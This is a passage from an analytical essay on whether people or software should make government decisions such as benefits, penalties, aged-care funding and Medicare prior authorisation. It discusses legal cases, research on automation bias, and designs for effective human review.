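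Officials and software can also be equally accurate but differ in whom their errors affect. Say each makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 files. The officials' mistakes may be scattered, while the software's may all fall on the 40 people whose circumstances the form doesn't cover, and fall on them again next year. Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* calls the risk of human decisions "the unequal treatment of equals" and the risk of automated ones "the equal treatment of unequals". It suggests that, once the technology is good enough, the law should accept more of the second risk. That seems fair for speeding fines, but not for people whose circumstances the form never covers.

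Agencies could limit the damage by letting people ask to be treated as exceptions. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by individualization, uncertainty and harm. Roughly, an agency would need to be more careful when a rule takes little account of the individual, when its result is doubtful, and when a mistake would hurt the person badly.

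In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that a person adds much here, because laws often list the only facts that count. If Nora's income is over a fixed ceiling, the nephew is irrelevant whether an official or a program decides. Even an open standard, he adds, tends to develop into narrower rules after hundreds or thousands of decisions. But this requires many similar cases, which don't exist when a fact is unforeseen.

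Huq's evidence on what happens when people get more discretion is harder to answer. Until 2005, US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory, and differences between judges' sentences rose sharply. One study he cites found that they had doubled, and that a defendant could get six more months just for being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. A few judges may have been responding to circumstances the guidelines had missed, but a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge a defendant happens to get. An agency that gives officials enough discretion to notice the nephew also lets harsh officials treat people more harshly.

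After noticing a new fact, somebody must also decide how much it should count. If neither the statute nor past cases settle that, the decision is a small piece of lawmaking, so it matters who makes it, even if a program would reach the same answer.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect arguments based on human insight to weaken as machines improve. They defend human judgement on a ground that would hold even if machines got better results. They call it role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be open to the effects of such decisions. On this view, the legal system will not be ready for machine judges until machines can also be defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft, by contrast, could one day be on trial herself, with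 the neighbour on the jury. This gives her a reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I", and makes the verdict a form of self-rule.

The idea explains a complaint that has nothing to do with accuracy. In a country where only nobles could be judges and the criminal law didn't apply to nobles, commoners could reasonably object to being judged by them, even if the nobles judged perfectly.

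However, role-reversibility fits many administrative decisions badly. A visa officer who is a Canadian citizen will never need a Canadian visa, so applicants have never had this protection. A tribunal judge with a good salary and pension could end up claiming a housing allowance, but she probably won't. If such a remote possibility satisfies the ideal, it isn't clear how much the ideal protects Nora. If it doesn't, many existing human decisions fail the test too.

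Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might meet in a different way. One such end is presumably to stop powerful people from imposing burdens they will never bear. A program has no privileges to protect, though the people who instruct it may. Parliament could insist that penalty software treat ministers and the software's designers like everybody else. This would work for rules that somebody has thought about, but it would do less for Nora's nephew, because the program would settle his case before anybody who lives under the law had considered it.

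Henderson and Brennan-Marquez rest more of the argument on mercy in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They say that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. Mercy usually means that someone who could insist on the full penalty chooses not to. Designers could have software halve the fine of every first offender who is seriously ill, but that would just be a more lenient rule.

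Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so mercy can't support a right to a human decision. That seems correct, but a government can still have good reason to keep a power to show mercy. This requires only an official who can reduce a penalty after software has decided the case. Mercy is therefore a better reason to keep a person at the end of the process than to have a person decide everything from the start.

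### Being heard

Cary Coglianese, who, with Lehr, argued that US law can accommodate accurate software, thinks an automated government could be smarter, fairer and more accountable than today's but still lack empathy. Applying the *Mathews* test wouldn't fix this, because it leaves out listening and concern almost entirely.

He thinks having officials make the decisions would bring back their inconsistency and bias for the sake of one thing they do well. He suggests that courts could instead develop a right to human empathy, so that in important matters a person affected by an automated process could talk to someone who listens and helps. Automation might free up staff for these conversations. By one estimate he cites, US federal employees spend only about 2% of their time, or less than an hour a week, communicating with people outside their agencies.

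This separates listening from deciding, but the two probably don't separate so cleanly. If an official sympathises with Nora about the nephew but can't change anything, she may leave angrier than she arrived. The listener would at least need the power to put the nephew on file, stop the deductions and make the system decide again. An official with those powers is close to being a decision-maker, and an agency short of money might prefer to hire listeners who lack them.

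Huq questions whether facing a human official is good for anyone's dignity. In a busy system, a powerful stranger may judge you in a few minutes, hear all your failings and perhaps take a dislike to you. A machine that doesn't judge people personally might be easier to bear. He also suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is partly a habit that our children may not share. Officials who act on empathy can also act on bias. He points to Britain's National Health Service as an example of compassion that came from building an institution rather than from relying on kinder staff.

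He is probably right about some claimants. A man who has to describe his incontinence to qualify for help may well prefer to do so on a form. This is a good argument for letting people choose, which a right to talk to somebody would allow.

The harder question is whether being heard matters apart from how it feels. Suppose Nora talks for an hour by video to a warm, patient official, wins her case, and learns a week later that the official was software. If being heard were only a feeling, she would have no grounds for complaint. Most people would probably think she has some, but part of her complaint is that the agency deceived her. If the agency had told her at the start, it would be harder to say what was missing.

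What was missing seems to matter most when the agency accuses Nora of something. An accusation of fraud comes from a community she belongs to, and she may want a member of that community to consider her explanation and withdraw the accusation. A correct output of "no fraud found" doesn't obviously do the same. Hardly anyone wants something comparable when applying for a permit for a bedroom window. But someone might if a refused permit leaves her without a home or a livelihood, even though nobody has accused her of anything.

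### Somebody who answers for it

Lawyers looking for a rule that official decisions need a human mind often turn first to *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case about a computer-generated tax letter, but its facts make it an awkward precedent. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest that his accountant had asked the tax office to waive. An official sent him, without reading it, a letter saying the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 as a "payout figure" that included interest. According to the judgment, Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day. The office later said it had sent the letter in error, and waived only a very small part of the interest.

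The two judges in the majority agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant. But they held that a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it, and the official had reached no conclusion about the interest because he mistakenly thought he had no authority to waive so much. They accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare.

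AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority took their test from an earlier refugee case. That case concerned when a tribunal's decision had become final, and nobody doubted that a person had made it. Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the test fairly described how people usually decide but was a poor guide to a case about a computer-generated letter. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

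Kerr would have asked whether the official was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. If a typist makes a mistake in a dictated letter and the official signs it unread, the agency has still sent the letter. Otherwise an agency could disown any letter by showing that its official had been thinking something else. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials worked more closely with computer programs. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal from Pintarich, and the tax office has since endorsed the majority's test, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

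So a rule that seems to defend human judgement allowed the state to back out of its own letter. The rule helps only people who want to show that no decision was made, and Pintarich wanted the opposite. Nora, faced with a penalty that no official had considered, could argue that without a mental process there was no decision to penalise her. She would lose that argument wherever a computer-delegation law applied. The majority also said its test might not suit every issue.

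A legislature could protect both of them by setting different rules for automated decisions that help people and those that burden them. An automated letter waiving a debt would bind the agency once the person had relied on it, while an automated penalty would not take effect until an official had considered the case.

An official can sometimes answer for a decision without having thought about it. In Canada, a Director General answers for visa findings she has never seen. This is adequate for approvals, because if the software goes wrong, she can explain what happened, get it fixed and take the blame. When decisions are coercive, we have a further reason to want a person in each case, because a person can refuse. Michigan's staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. Software replaced much of their work, which removed that restraint from the cases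 it handled.

Huq accepts that human involvement can act as friction on the state, since automation makes each use of power easier. But he thinks governments usually have more direct ways to limit themselves. In New South Wales, for instance, an order to take money from a person's bank account for unpaid fines must leave a minimum balance, even if no official looks at the order. This rule protects people only from harms that somebody has anticipated. An official who notices that an order would take the money for a child's operation can stop it without waiting for a new rule.

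Human review need not be very expensive. If officials spent three minutes on each of the state's 1.6 million yearly bank orders, the work would take 80,000 hours, or fewer than 50 full-time staff. But three minutes may not be enough time to exercise judgement.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq wrote partly in response to laws and rulings that were moving towards a right to a human decision, such as Article 22 of European data protection law and a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community. He argues that such a right is harder to define than it looks, because people choose the training data, label it and maintain the system, so every "machine decision" already involves people. The right must therefore mean that a person steps in after the machine has classified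 a particular individual.

Huq tests this on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, and she was denied federal housing assistance until a conscientious person looked into it. Huq asks what would happen if everyone in her position could appeal to a person. The people who appeal may be those with the most money or education, and some of them will be lying. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a similar example, in which wealthy parents object to their children's deservedly low grades and talk officials into raising them.

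Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of those 50 appeal, and 25 win. But 170 of the people it rightly refused also appeal, and 40 of them win. That leaves 25 wrongful refusals and adds 40 wrongful approvals, so the appeals raise the number of errors from 50 to 65.

Huq would instead give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it rates at 30% turn out to have the predicted feature. The right Huq proposes also covers due process, privacy and equality. If the system that flagged Taylor was flawed, the agency should have to repair it for everyone. He worries that correcting decisions one person at a time can delay such repairs.

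Insisting on human judgement can lead to worse decisions. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. With people making the choices instead, the city found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

But counting errors equally makes appeals look worse than they are, at least for penalties. If the 1,000 people had been fined for fraud, the appeals would have cleared 25 innocent people and let off 40 guilty ones. Anyone who thinks punishing an innocent person is at least twice as bad as letting off a guilty one should want those appeals.

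Huq also argues that a mistake in one case isn't necessarily a wrong, since criminal courts knowingly accept some risk of convicting the innocent. Yet criminal courts also let a convicted person appeal, even if the court's error rate is low. The agency owes everybody a good system, but even if it provides one, it may still owe Nora a correction.

Another answer draws on Huq's own distinction between predicting and blaming. Suppose a woman's laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. While she is out, she can guess that it is blue and will usually be right, but she would make the same guess if it were red. A friend who sees the screen would know if it were red. Now suppose 90% of claimants with Nora's profile hide income, and the agency fines all of them. It will be right nine times out of ten, but Nora will pay the fine whether or not she hid anything, so the fine gives her no reason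 to be honest.

Huq thinks this does little to support a general right to a human decision, because governments in 2020 mostly used machine learning to make predictions, and software can also use evidence about the individual. Both points are fair, but an automated fraud penalty depends on a finding about the past. His distinction is therefore a good reason to let agencies use statistics to choose whom to check, but to forbid penalties based on statistics alone.

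Huq and his critics are closer on Nora's appeal than one might expect. He would not use machines for ethically charged judgements, and he thinks they are unsuitable for many matters that now go to trial. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also stresses that he isn't advocating replacing officials immediately or indiscriminately. But his limits depend on what machines can do, and he set them before language models could discuss whether a repayment was reasonable. Such limits can disappear as the technology improves, so anyone who would still want people in charge of punishment needs a different reason.

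### Where each line would fall

Each of the four claims gives a different boundary between work for software and work for people.

| Claim | Permits and routine benefits | Sanctions and disputes | Where the line falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unforeseen facts | Applies if the rule has open terms | Applies often | Between closed lists of facts and words like "reasonable" |
| Role-reversibility | Hardly applies | Applies to accusations of wrongdoing | Between granting things and judging conduct |
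| Being heard | Applies if a refusal would be devastating | Applies to serious losses and accusations | At a certain size of loss or blame |
| Answering for force | One official can answer for the whole system | An official should answer for each case | Where the state takes something by force |

As software improves and agencies find ways to test it on unusual cases, fewer decisions may need a human because of unforeseen facts, but the role-reversibility argument applies however good the software is.

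The same decision can also fall on different sides of these lines. If an agency refuses Nora an allowance because her income is over a fixed ceiling, it isn't judging her conduct or taking anything she already has, and no new fact could change the result. But if the refusal means she will lose her flat, she has a strong claim to talk to somebody who can check the income figure. A small parking fine is the reverse, since the state is using force but the driver loses little. It seems enough for software to issue the fine and, if the driver objects, for an official to consider it before anyone collects the money.

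Permits need some care even when software only approves them, because an approval can harm someone who didn't apply. If a program lets a landlord build an extension because the drawings meet every listed measurement, the landlord has no complaint. But the woman next door, who repairs watches at her kitchen window, will lose her daylight. The rules may not account for her work, and she never filled in a form where she could have mentioned it.

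## What human review of automated decisions does in practice

Many governments try to satisfy both sides by having software propose a decision and an official review it. In Nora's case, the software might propose a repayment and a penalty, and an official would read her file before the agency sent the demand. The agency would keep much of the speed of automation, and the official could notice the nephew.

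Whether the official can do this depends on her working conditions. She needs:

- time to read the file
- the evidence behind the proposal, as well as the result
- enough knowledge to recognise a mistake
- the power to change the result
- managers who won't hold it against her if she does

Polish job centres seem to have lacked several of these. From 2014 they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Jędrzej Niklas's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019). They reportedly had little time, feared their supervisors' reaction and thought the computer was objective. The program might also have been right most of the time, but the 0.58% figure doesn't measure its accuracy.

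### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. If they had automation bias, they would have followed the algorithm more often than the expert. They didn't in any of the experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants.

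In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not do this, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefit scandal. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, and that alertness could wear off.

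Participants might have followed both the algorithm and the expert too readily, and a comparison between the two can't detect that, so it doesn't show that officials review software well.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, measured the harm from bad advice more directly. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got sound recommendations for all six cases, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored about 85% on diagnosis and the second about 73%, even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial was small and the doctors weren't officials, but a referee in Nevada who reads a fluent draft ruling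 with a mistake in it is in much the same position as the second group.

A good automated system would rarely make mistakes, which could make them harder for reviewers to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading a benefit file is a different task, but if rarity has the same effect there, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the mistakes as the software improves. Fewer mistakes would still get through in total, but there would be reason to doubt that reviewers will catch the ones good software makes.

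*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight. Green concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because a promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame from the agency's leaders to its front-line staff. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to produce evidence that its proposed form of review works and to get the public's approval for the plan.

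### Where reviewers caught mistakes

Some reviewers do much better. For a while, a technical fault caused the Allegheny child-welfare tool to show hotline staff wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied those cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

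Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues looked at four years of decisions from the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If staff had followed the tool, the gap between the rates at which they referred Black and white children for investigation would have been 20%. Their actual decisions reduced it to 9%. Their effect on accuracy was less clear, so the smaller gap may have come with some worse predictions.

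The hotline staff knew what the caller had said and the tool did not, an advantage many reviewers lack. This fits a wider pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. An official who reads the same bank records as the software will probably add less than one who phones Nora.

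Case studies of real agencies can't show how often this happens. Putri and Syahrina's *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* reviews 21 of them from 2020 to 2025. Officials in employment services seem to have lost the most room for judgement and police officers the least, though only one of the studies covered policing. The review compares how much freedom officials kept, but answering the question would also require knowing how many mistakes they caught, which few agencies measure.

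### Australia's aged-care tool

An older Australian who wants subsidised help at home first talks to a trained assessor, who enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another rates how urgent the case is. The national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the first algorithm as "rules-based", so it applies fixed rules. The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, being placed one level too low can cost a person between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

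Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had no power to change the algorithm's result. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the official who formally makes the decision serves. A department representative replied that this official decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

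Checking the answers can catch mistakes that would lead to the wrong funding level, but it can't help someone whose answers are all correct and whose result is still wrong. Suppose an assessor learns that a woman's husband, who lifts her out of bed every morning, is about to have surgery. The assessor can write this in a free-text field, but the algorithm doesn't use those fields. If none of the fixed answers covers it, the surgery can't affect her funding. The assessor can still mention it in the support plan, but the plan has to fit the funding the algorithm allows.

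Assessors could override the tool during a small trial in 2022, in which actors played older people. The government decided to remove that power before the 2024–25 budget, citing inconsistency. The department said that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20–25% of packages nationally were at the highest level, but in some places the share was as high as 60%.

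That is a serious problem, but as with the cut to Nora's allowance, removing noise helps only if little bias remains, and there is little evidence about how much does. The Hindustan Times article says experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for. There is no public evidence that anyone checked those estimates against the services people turned out to need. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law.

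Brennan and colleagues report that people had requested 834 reviews by March 2026. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests later reached 989, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing.

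Of the reviews that ended with the decision either upheld or changed, 59% changed it. As with other appeals, this share does not show how often the tool is wrong, and neither does the small number of requests out of what were probably more than 100,000 assessments.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began an investigation in April and published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published some information about the funding algorithm three weeks before the report, but he wasn't yet sure outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who was given a wait of ten to eleven months.

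The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically right, so nobody outside the department can say how often an override would be justified. He found that the department had failed to check whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. Some assessors may therefore lack the training to use an override well.

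He recommended that the law let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to an escalation route for complex cases. Assessors can use that route to change the tool's inputs, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

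In November 2026 a Senate committee's interim report went further, making 19 recommendations that included an immediate change in the law to let a person intervene at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The opposition's Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill to let qualified assessors change the tool's result. The bill would also require the department to explain in each notice how it had used the tool, and would let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a reassessment.

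The committee's choice of timing matters because an assessor, who may have just spent three hours with the person, can see at once that the result makes no sense. A later review happens only if a frail person or her family realises that something is wrong and asks for one. The NDIS law has a similar weakness, since only the agency's chief executive can correct what a program has done.

If assessors could override the tool and moved 10,000 people up a level, at perhaps A$10,000 each, the government would have to find A$100 million a year or make others wait longer. Overrides would also bring back some inconsistency. The department could limit that by asking for a written reason each time and comparing how often different assessors override the tool. An assessor who raised the funding of 40% of her clients, when her colleagues raised 5%, would have to explain the difference.

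### Medicare's WISeR programme

The American government has taken nearly the opposite approach in Medicare, its health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Since January 2026, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, doctors in six states have needed approval for certain treatments that Medicare used to cover without prior approval. Six private companies, one for each state, use AI to check requests against Medicare's rules. Only a licensed clinician may recommend refusing payment, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

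Medicare had reason to examine some of these treatments more closely. Average spending per use of skin substitutes, which cover wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

Unlike the Australian assessors, a clinician can overrule the software. But she works for, or on behalf of, a company that Medicare pays a percentage of the money saved by refusing care. According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), Medicare says it will also penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates.

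Those penalties would have to be large. Suppose a company gets 10% of the savings (an invented figure) and wrongly refuses ten injections that cost $1,000 each. If doctors appeal one refusal and win, the company still earns $100 for each of the other nine, so it profits unless the penalty for the overturned refusal is more than $900. Medicare could avoid this problem by paying a flat fee for each request, whatever the outcome.

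Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first results, comparing the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other listed services by 19.5%, relative to elsewhere, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Use of services that didn't need approval didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the drop.

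Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of having to ask permission at all. Some doctors may have stopped proposing the treatments, and some patients may have given up. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who for years had driven two and a half hours to get an injection for his back pain. Under the new rules, he made the trip twice for one injection. A patient who skips the second trip never gets a refusal, so no clinician reviews his case and he isn't counted in any appeal rate.

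In Texas, officials and the contractor estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the programme. The contractor, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. Both claims could easily be true. If software approves the simple requests, clinicians see mainly the doubtful ones, just as Canadian visa officers see mostly weaker files. The clinicians may come to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

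There appear to be no public figures on how often the clinicians disagree with the software or how long they spend on a request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records, which show that within three months Medicare had asked at least four of the six companies to explain problems such as delays and technical failures or submit plans to fix them, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

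Medicare could check whether the clinicians are doing their job. Independent doctors with no share in the savings could review and decide a random sample of refused requests without knowing the original decision. Researchers could also follow up patients like Curry, whose doctors would have ordered a treatment before 2026 but now don't.

### When a score is already the decision

An agency may say that its software only advises and that an official decides. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar claim in the 2023 SCHUFA case. A lender had refused someone credit after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. When the person asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

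Article 22, the EU's limit on fully automated decisions, applied to the credit-scoring company SCHUFA only if SCHUFA, rather than the lender, had made the decision. The Court's test was whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection that would leave the applicant unable to get an explanation of the score from either the lender or SCHUFA. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did, but it argued that it hadn't decided anything, which would mean it had no duty to explain.

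The same reasoning applies to public bodies that buy or share scores. If Nora's agency gets a fraud score from another department and cuts off nearly everyone who scores above 80, Article 22 may still apply even if an official signs each letter. A national law could still authorise such a system.

The Court didn't say what counts as "strongly". An official who agrees with a score 98% of the time may be copying it, or may have read every file and found that the score was usually right. The legal outcome therefore depends on how much the official relies on the score, which an agency can't establish from the agreement rate alone. If the EU rule applied to them, Australia's aged-care tool would be an easy case, because the official has to accept its result, and WISeR would be a harder one.

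### Designs that give review substance

Many systems offer a review only to people who ask. Suppose software proposes 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, and 20 of those 100 people appeal. Even perfect reviewers could correct only 20 mistakes. If officials had to review every refusal before it took effect, and caught 40% of the mistakes, they would correct 40. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing all 1,000 would take about 330 hours. That is worth the time for penalties and for refusals that could make someone lose their home, but probably wasteful for a small change in a payment that the agency can easily reverse.

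A reviewer will be more independent if she reaches her own view before she sees the software's answer. IRCC does something like this when it sends officers some of the visa files that its software has already approved. If officers reviewed every case this way, the software would save little time, but an agency could do it for a random tenth of cases and compare the reviewers' decisions with the software's.

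Publishing how often reviewers change a result is cheaper, and it would have drawn attention to Poland's 0.58%. In Australia, department officials couldn't tell the Senate how many times assessors had challenged the algorithm's result. But an override rate is easy to misread. All three of these hypothetical agencies change 2% of 1,000 proposed refusals:

| Wrong refusals proposed | Share that reviewers catch | Refusals changed | Wrong refusals left |
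| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |

For simplicity, the reviewers in the table never change a correct refusal. The first agency has excellent reviewers and the third has nearly useless ones, but an outsider who sees only the override rate can't tell the two agencies apart.

Seeded test cases can show an agency what share of mistakes its reviewers catch. Airports already use them. Their X-ray software inserts pictures of weapons into scans of real luggage to test whether screeners notice. A benefits agency could mix 100 files with known mistakes into its reviewers' ordinary work. If they caught about 40, the agency would know that it resembled the second row and that about 30 wrong refusals were still getting through. With only 100 files, the true share of mistakes caught could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%, which is precise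 enough to tell the three agencies apart. Test files would also make mistakes less rare, which might keep reviewers alert.

The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones. A file with a missing digit in the claimant's income tests whether reviewers can spot a typing error, but it is weak evidence of whether they would notice Nora's nephew. Past appeals are a good source because someone has already identified the error. The agency should also use the results to check reviewers' workload and training before it blames individuals. If reviewers catch 80% of mistakes with half an hour for each file and 30% with five minutes, the agency has learned how much time review takes.

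The software can also help by listing the missing facts that could change the outcome, as the SPEC method does for unemployment claims. An official who receives only "overpaid, 94% confidence" can do little except agree or start from scratch, but one who receives "no evidence of what the sister's deposits were for" can call to ask about them.

This works only for gaps the software recognises, and reviewers might stop looking for others. So the agency should include some test files in which the software's list leaves out an important fact, and check whether reviewers ask about it.
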